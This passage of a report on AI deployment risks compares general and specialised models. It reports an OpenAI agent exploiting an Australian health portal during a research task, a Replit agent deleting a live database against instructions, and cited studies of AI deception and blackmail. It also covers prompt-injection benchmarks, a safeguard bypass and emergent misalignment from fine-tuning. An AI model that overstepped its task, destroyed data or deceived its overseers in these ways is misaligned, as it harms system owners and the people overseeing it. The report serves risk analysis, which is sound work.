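Evidence on whether stronger models are easier to hijack is less clear. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel agencies in which agents do ordinary jobs while reading text that may contain an attack. The more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack successfully, partly because weak models often failed to finish the attacker's job even when they followed the attacker's instructions. Developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks, so a current frontier model may well be harder to hijack than a cheap one. But an attacker who succeeds still gains the use of a more capable model.

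### When an agent goes beyond its task

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing what looks like ordinary desk research. Its task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) also reports that officials described the task as health research.

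The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the national health insurance system. OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. Information Age reports that it retrieved both public and non-public data.

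The direct damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything. The breach still caused a political crisis. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*), and the government set up a task force.

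To research medical spending, the agent needed to search, read tables and compare figures. It didn't need its ability to exploit a flaw in a server. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". A model well below the frontier might therefore also be able to breach a poorly protected website.

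OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation, not in a customer's product. The model was unreleased and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have, so the formula's *f* was unusually high. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often a commercial research assistant would break into a website. It is much better evidence that *a* is above zero for the model's own route, because the agent used a harmful ability to finish an innocent task when nobody had asked for a break-in.

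Such events are probably rare per task. OpenAI found the breach by searching what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed six other incidents in September. A few known incidents among billions of runs imply a very low rate, though the search may have missed some. Customers also send models billions of requests, so even a low rate could produce some incidents in ordinary use.

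The delay in finding the breach matters for *d* because an undetected intruder can do more damage. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, and first emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10. OpenAI had detailed records of its agent's actions and specialists to search them, both of which a small company using an agent for market research may lack.

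In an earlier incident, in July 2025, a commercial coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no changes. A less general model wouldn't have prevented this, because a coding agent needs to be able to change databases. Replit instead began to limit what the agent could reach, by separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

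The insurer's sorter has little opportunity to go beyond its task. It has no tools, and it stops after reading one email and returning one label. An agent would have more opportunity if the insurer asked it to "resolve" each claim and let it search the internet for evidence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more general argument for specialised systems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them reach their goals. Other things being equal, he expects specialised systems of this kind to be easier to prevent from seeking power in harmful ways. A system that excels at designing proteins but can't hack computers, persuade people or handle money would have few ways to gain power, and its developers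 would have a narrower range of behaviour to check.

Carlsmith nevertheless saw strong reasons to expect general systems. Some valuable jobs require many different skills at once, and it may be more efficient to train one broad system and adapt it than to build a separate system for each task. Most domain-specific models now start as general ones, which supports the second reason.

Building a specialist by fine-tuning a general model weakens the safety argument, which depends on the system lacking the dangerous abilities. A model fine-tuned to research medical spending may still be able to break into a server. The argument also concerns systems that act far more independently than an email sorter, so it gives a deployer more reason to specialise an agent than a classifier.

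### Whether the deployer can measure what the model does

Relins and Birks argue that a general model can also prevent a deployer from finding out how well it does even the job it was bought for. Their evidence comes from policing, where, under official guidance, AI tools should be accurate, unbiased and explainable, and someone should be accountable for the results.

A tool is easier to check when its task is bounded. If a tool estimates whether a person will reoffend, its developer can compare the estimates with what happened and calculate the error rate. The developer can then compare error rates across ethnicity, sex or age to look for bias, and vary the inputs to see which ones affect the score. Because the tool returns a score, it is also fairly clear where its contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins. Relins and Birks point out that some narrow tools have a poor record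 in criminal justice, but that researchers could measure those tools' failings. They don't claim that a bounded task makes a tool safe.

Open-ended text is much harder to check. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving out something important, even if every sentence in it is true. There is no agreed way to turn such faults into an error rate. Bias can also appear in word choice, as when a model describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". A model's explanation of its conclusion can be convincing but have little to do with how the model reached it.

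Relins and Birks argue that human review helps less than it seems to. An officer can combine a risk score with other knowledge of the case, but can verify a finished analysis only by repeating most of the work, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. They also argue that a general model's test results in one setting are a poor guide to its performance in another, because the task and the standard of success change.

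The insurer's sorter is a good test of this argument because it uses a general model for a bounded task. Every output is one of twelve labels, and the insurer can compare each one with the correct answer. Testing the sorter takes the same 1,800 or so labelled emails as testing a specialised model would.

The insurer can measure bias too. Suppose the model misfiles 4% of emails from fluent English speakers and 9% of those from people who write English as a second language. The insurer needs about 380 emails from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. If only a tenth of its 1,800 test emails come from second-language writers, it has 180 from that group and must collect more. It would face the same problem with a classifier it had trained itself.

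Some checks on explanations also work through an API. The insurer can delete the word "water" from an email, run the model again and see whether the label changes. This gives evidence about what influenced the result without relying on the model's own account, though it doesn't reveal the model's internal workings. Responsibility is also reasonably clear, since the label determines which team gets the email and a claims handler decides the claim.

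So the loss of measurability comes mainly from open-ended output, which a general model doesn't have to produce. Relins and Birks's rule of classifying a system by the model inside it is therefore too broad for accuracy and bias on the insurer's own task. The rule makes more sense for security, because a good score on ordinary emails is no evidence of how the model will respond to a hostile one.

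The argument about updates does apply to the sorter. If a developer changes a general model's training, the old test results no longer describe the model in use, so the insurer needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes. This is easy if it has kept its labelled emails.

Relins and Birks's strongest point against the insurer is that it might skip testing. To build a classifier, the insurer would have to label emails, which would give it most of what it needs for a basic test. With a general model, it can write a prompt in an afternoon and start using the sorter without labelling any emails. The insurer can still run the checks, but they have become optional, which is partly why Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools.

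The model's excess capability also makes it easy to move from a task the insurer can measure to one it can't. A manager who likes the sorter may ask for a short summary of each claim next to the label. A general model needs only one more sentence in the prompt to do this, whereas a classifier trained from scratch would require a new project, and someone would probably ask how to test it. A handler can check a label in seconds by reading the email, but checking a summary of a forty-page claim file requires reading all forty pages.

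## What happens when many deployers rely on the same few models?

When many organisations run the same model, a fault in it or an interruption in its supply can affect all their customers at once. The harm is greatest when someone the model treats wrongly has nowhere else to go. Buying from different developers helps less than one might expect, because leading language models often make the same mistakes. But the developer of a shared model can fix a fault once for everyone.

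### The same people rejected everywhere

Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject any given person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. About 401,000 people are rejected at least once, but practically everyone gets a loan from somebody. If all ten lenders use one model in the same way, it may reject the same 50,000 people everywhere, while the other 950,000 are accepted by all ten.

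Each case has 500,000 wrongful rejections and the same error rate at every lender, so no lender could tell them apart by testing its own system.

Lenders with different models can fall between these extremes. Suppose 40,000 of the applicants have irregular incomes, and every lender's model wrongly rejects 90% of them but only about 1.5% of everyone else. Each lender's error rate is still about 5%, but all ten wrongly reject the same roughly 14,000 people.

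Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{every system fails the same person})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

Independent errors would produce a value of 1. If two lenders each wrongly reject 5% of applicants, independent errors would lead both to wrongly reject the same applicant 0.25% of the time. Sharing one model raises that rate to 5%, which gives a value of 0.05/0.0025, or 20. Bommasani and colleagues suggest this could matter in hiring, because over 30 of the 100 largest American companies used the same vendor, HireVue, in 2021.

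The insurer's email sorter is a milder case, because a policyholder normally sends a claim to only one insurer. If fifty insurers use the same model, they may all misfile claims about drones, but each customer is affected by only one insurer's mistake. Attacks are more worrying, because an email whose hidden instructions work on one insurer's model has a good chance of working on the others. Differences in the insurers' prompts and permissions may limit the damage.

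### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method it replaces and nothing unexpected happens.

A small invented example shows how. Two firms choose from three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Every ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. Each firm's own reviewers rank the candidates correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other firm's reviewers. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks them correctly 80% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

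| What the firm uses | Its rival uses its own reviewers | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| The algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

A firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 5.00, less than the 5.13 each would get if both kept their own reviewers. The shared ranking is reversed 20% of the time, and both firms then miss the best candidate. With separate reviewers, they both miss that candidate only 9% of the time.

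Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on ranking errors, there is always some more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. An algorithm that is accurate enough avoids it, and in the example both firms would gain from sharing one that was right 83% of the time.

The loss in the example is only 2.5%, and recent theory suggests that small losses may be typical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that the option to share a technology can reduce welfare only modestly if firms choose rationally whether to adopt it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and identifies no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves other models of hiring for future work. These results concern overall welfare, so a small loss could still include serious harm to a person every firm rejects.

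*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also traces much of the problem to lost information. Ten firms that judge candidates separately produce ten estimates of each candidate, but only one if they all use the same algorithm. A shared system that averaged many independent estimates would become almost certain to pick the best candidates as the number of estimates grew. Whether language models could supply such estimates depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

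### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

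More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the 71-model data, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On these estimates, two leading models from rival companies would share more errors than two average models from the same company.

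Some of this agreement may be less troubling than it looks. Certain wrong answers are nearly right, so even good models may give them. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models would also appear to share an error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models' votes probably explain part of the majority vote's shortfall, but a deployer can't assume that polling several models will correct their errors.

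Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An insurer that checks its email sorter with a second model should therefore still compare some of the sorter's labels with a person's.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some may have been unsuitable. If all the firms had used one model's ranking, 75% would have got none.

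The results were more favourable to a shared model when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one. Applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. The number of applications a person could send also mattered less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Firms made their best hires with the latest models from several companies, so accuracy made up for some loss of diversity.

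Lending is more like the interviews than the jobs. A firm with a vacancy has to keep looking until it finds someone, which gives lower-ranked applicants a chance, but a lender can refuse everyone its model rejects.

Markets may also make models' choices less similar over time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models act for shippers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to the models' choices. Those choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models took part.

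### Specialists with a common base

Many specialised models start from the same few base models, so they could inherit the same faults. Bommasani and colleagues tested this and got mixed results.

They first tested the effect of shared training data, using German credit records and US census data. Models trained on identical examples were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on different examples from the same source, even though both groups of models were almost equally accurate. There were exceptions, partly because few people were failed by every model.

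The researchers then built models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. They built some on CLIP, a general image model, and trained others from scratch. They expected the CLIP-based models to share more failures, but the models trained from scratch shared more. They suggest that CLIP's broader training may have kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

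The amount of further training mattered too. Models shared more failures when the researchers left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model. They saw the same pattern with RoBERTa, a language model, although those tests compared groups rather than individuals. These models were small by current standards, but the results suggest that models built on a common base may share faults and should be checked for them. Specialized models with different bases may also fail together if they learn from the same data.

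### A model withdrawn in one evening

A shared model can also become unavailable to all its customers at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By contrast, OpenAI usually promises six months' notice before it retires a model.

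The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were over 100 of them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

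Access during those weeks depended partly on which version a customer had. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept an earlier preview of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded a reversal, arguing that the ban disarmed defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the withdrawal also alarmed European and Canadian leaders because it showed that US rules could suddenly cut off projects abroad.

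Most commercial customers probably suffered little lasting damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so they had hardly any time to build products on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. An insurer whose email sorter ran on Haiku would have had no interruption. If the order had covered a model that companies had used for a year, all of them would have needed a replacement at once, and changing models often takes weeks.

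A second supplier helps only if it offers a different model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5 through their cloud services, but its withdrawal applied to those services too. A deployer could protect itself better by keeping a tested alternative from another developer, or its own copy of an open model.

The order also gives deployers a reason to avoid models more capable than their tasks require. Governments have the strongest security reasons to restrict the most capable models, so an insurer that uses one to sort emails takes on an unnecessary risk of interruption. That risk remains, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned share sale that government actions could disrupt its business and reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

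### One repair for every customer

The same episode shows the main safety advantage of a shared model. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Every Fable 5 customer got this protection without doing anything. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards before the launch, and an insurer with one small model could hardly match that effort.

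If a thousand deployers run their own copies of an open model, every deployer has to learn about a fault and install the repair, and some won't. Specialised models fine-tuned from it may need separate repairs, because correcting the open model doesn't change copies that deployers have already trained further.

When a provider repairs a shared model, the side effects spread as widely as the repair. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The repair also applied only to Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, several other models, including the much cheaper Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

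Developers can also find some faults more easily than others. Security researchers can report a way around a model's safeguards, and the developer can reproduce it. But if ten lenders wrongly reject the same applicant, the developer may never learn of the error. Each lender sees only its own decision, so somebody would have to combine the lenders' records to find the pattern.

### Do narrow tasks pay for frontier models?

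Deployers may also add to risk by funding the development of more capable models. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain that training a leading model has a very large fixed cost, while serving another customer costs comparatively little, so a developer with more customers can spread that fixed cost more widely. The same model can also do many kinds of task, so income from sorting emails, writing software and answering customers can help pay for a single training run. Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among developers, but warn that these economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market in future.

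The argument is sound, but short, routine tasks earn developers very little. At 1 cent per email, the insurer pays $1,200 a year to sort 10,000 emails a month with a frontier model. A developer would need about 830,000 such customers to earn $1 billion a year. Narrow tasks that involve long documents or many steps would earn more.

Published revenue figures don't show how much of AI developers' income comes from narrow tasks. Developers that sell shares to the public have to report their income, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is part of that process, but total sales combine revenue from uses as different as email sorters and coding agents. Ramp's breakdown of spending by department is more informative. Even if all the customer support spending in its October figures went on narrow tasks, it would be less than a fifth of what engineering teams spent.

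Sales figures also leave out the cost of serving each task, so they don't show how much is left for training. They don't show what a developer would have done without the money, either. Investors can pay for a training run years before customers do, and their decisions depend on what they expect AI to earn later. Growing income from routine work might encourage them, but a single impressive coding model might too.

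Moving to a weaker model reduces a deployer's contribution but doesn't necessarily end it. If the insurer switches from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 4.5, it still pays Anthropic, but about an eighth as much per email. Competition may reduce the developer's profit further. In an earlier paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market most cheaply. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

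## Are small or specialised models safer?

A model trained from scratch for one harmless task is safer than a general model because it lacks most of the abilities that could do serious damage. But most specialised models are general models with extra training, and that training often makes them more willing to help with harmful requests. Small models may fail more often than large ones, although their failures sometimes do less harm.

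### The argument for narrow systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the New York Times in 2025 that developers should stop deploying general-purpose models for everything. Goforth quotes the main passage in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Marcus cites studies in which generative AI deceived the people operating it, or tried blackmail when its survival was threatened. He says AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's self-driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

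For AlphaFold this is clearly right, since it has no language in which to threaten anyone.

A narrow system should also be easier to inspect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that developers can't find every harmful ability of a general model by testing. Developers train the model to prefer acceptable answers, ask testers to provoke bad ones, and train it again on the failures. Each round covers only a sample of what people might ask, so a good result suggests that the model will behave well in future but doesn't guarantee it.

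Narrow systems have part of this problem too. A self-driving car can meet more situations than anyone can test, but its developers know what kinds of failure to look for. The insurer's classifier could receive any email, yet its only possible failure is a wrong label.

Like Carlsmith's, these arguments depend on the system lacking other abilities, but a fine-tuned general model usually keeps some of them. Fine-tuning can also affect how the model uses them.

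### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests still does so after a customer fine-tunes it. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

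| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The top two rows show deliberate attacks. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and moderation software flagged none of the "obedient" examples. The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more to an honest deployer, because nobody was trying to make those models less safe. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Qi and colleagues used the same instructions before and after training on each dataset, so the instructions can't explain the increases.

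The Alpaca and Dolly datasets, however, train a model to answer all sorts of requests helpfully, which may itself encourage it to comply with harmful ones. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on emails and category labels is training it for one narrow task.

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on data closer to the insurer's, including medical exam questions, contract clauses and financial sentences labelled by sentiment, and gave them 200 harmful requests. Among models that already had safety training, the share of requests they complied with rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after training on healthcare data.

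Paramkusham also found that a punctuation error had distorted some earlier results. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe. This made one model's compliance rate look several times higher than it was.

Studies of specialised commercial and research models also disagree about how much specialisation affects safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the general Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical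 training.

Specialised training sometimes makes a model less safe. *TRIDENT* (2025), which tested models in finance, medicine and law, found that several specialist legal and financial models had the lowest safety scores. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's problem and offered workarounds. Specialisation doesn't always have this effect, though. In *FinGuard* (2026), a model trained to detect breaches of financial rules was slightly better than its general base model at recognising other unsafe text, with an F1 of 81.0 against 79.2 for users' queries. But recognising unsafe text is a different skill from refusing to produce it.

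Researchers have several explanations for the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes another explanation, in which a model's weights start in a "safe basin", a region of settings that all produce safe behaviour. Fine-tuning can push them out of it if the best settings for the new task lie elsewhere.

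Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data has had mixed results. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. In Paramkusham's experiments, a similar method raised compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average. The results may differ because Qi and colleagues added refusals, while Paramkusham added the preferred replies from a general collection of conversations. Even after taking precautions, a deployer can't assume that a fine-tuned model is as safe as its base model, and has to test it again.

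### Training on bad code can produce bad behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a summary of the version published in Nature, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

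The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the researchers chose those eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and in the original tests neither did those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So insecure code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment, and it matters whether the examples suggest an assistant that is harming its user.

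The effect also differs from the one Qi and colleagues found. Their fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests, whereas Betley's model refused a request for a napalm recipe but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Quanta Magazine reports that it gave such answers much more often than models that researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests.

Training on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in all eight cases, but not when it was trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful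 or incorrect datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost no increase in bad behaviour.

This is reassuring for an insurer with correctly labelled emails, and a few labelling errors are unlikely to matter much. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They warn that these are not safe limits, because much smaller amounts of deliberately poisoned data can have an effect.

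### Why it happens and what prevents it

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into patterns called features. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed such answers.

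One suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful expert to give bad medical advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain. The model then shows the villain's other behaviour too.

Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking the relevant internal patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random patterns left the rate at 27.5%, so the result wasn't just a side effect of interfering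 with the model.

Deployers without access to a model's internals have simpler options. Wang and colleagues found that training the model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases they studied, stopping the training early prevented misalignment while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task.

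These repairs can be less complete than they look. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers changed one of these, about being bored on a road trip, to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour hid the effects of training on insecure code, but misaligned answers returned when the prompt resembled the coding data.

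An insurer that tests a fine-tuned model should therefore include prompts that look like its claim emails. A standard list of safety questions could miss a problem that appears only in the setting where the insurer uses the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments did produce misalignment, but the results were very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to repair a model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. These findings are a reason to be cautious about both quick repairs and the most alarming results.

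### Does a smaller model reduce the risk?

Early results suggested that small models were less prone to emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o mini wasn't affected unless the prompt asked for code. Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs.

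Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They measured how much fine-tuning increased each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with the formula

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

where *r_b(M)* is how often the original model shows behaviour *b*, and *r_b(M′)* is how often the fine-tuned one does. If deception rises from 20% of answers to 60%, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, meaning that half of the possible increase has happened.

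Ministral-3-14B had the highest score averaged over behaviours and datasets, at 0.57. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.31, Qwen3-8B 0.24 and Qwen3-32B 0.20. Qwen3.8-27B scored almost zero, perhaps because its unusual design meant that the fine-tuning method changed less of the model. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been ordinary mistakes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion weights, so they couldn't check for a change at 200 billion. Their models trained on insecure code also gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. The high scores came mostly from training on other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from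 zero to about 41%. A deployer gets more protection from checking the training data than from choosing a small model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports little correlation between a model's size or capability and how well it resists hostile text. Zou and colleagues tested 19 leading models with attacks from a public competition, and nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. In the older AgentDojo tests, by contrast, more capable models tended to be easier to attack successfully. Neither result gives a deployer much reason to expect a smaller model to resist attacks better.

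### How often a model fails, and how much harm it does

The risk formula given earlier has separate terms for how often safeguards fail and how much damage follows, but safety tests usually measure only the first.

In their main experiment, Nakao and Takemoto put 72 language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medicine or ignoring an emergency alarm. The median proprietary model violated medical ethics in 23.7% of its responses, and the median open-weight model in 72.8%. The proprietary group included cheaper models as well as frontier ones, so this isn't a direct comparison of frontier models with small ones.

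Every model controlled the same robot with the same 11 skills, so a weak model that gives a patient the wrong medicine does as much harm as a strong model that makes the same mistake. When the deployer's permissions determine the damage, the model that fails least often is the safer choice, even if it is far more capable than the task requires.

When the damage depends on the model's abilities, a small model can be safer even if it refuses fewer harmful requests. Suppose a small model helps with 40 out of 100 requests to attack a computer system, and a frontier model helps with 4. If each attack causes $100 of damage with the small model's help and $10,000 with the frontier model's, the small model does $4,000 of damage in total and the frontier model does $40,000. The gap between real models may be much smaller than in this invented example. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, Haiku 4.5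 could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

A loss of safety training matters little for the insurer's sorter as long as the software accepts only the twelve labels. It becomes important if the insurer later uses the same fine-tuned model to answer customers.

### Specialised models can be dangerous too

Some specialised models are dangerous because of what they specialise in. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would need only a model with strong biological abilities, not a general one, to develop a new biological weapon. The opinion piece offers no measurements, but experiments with chemical and biological design software support its basic point.

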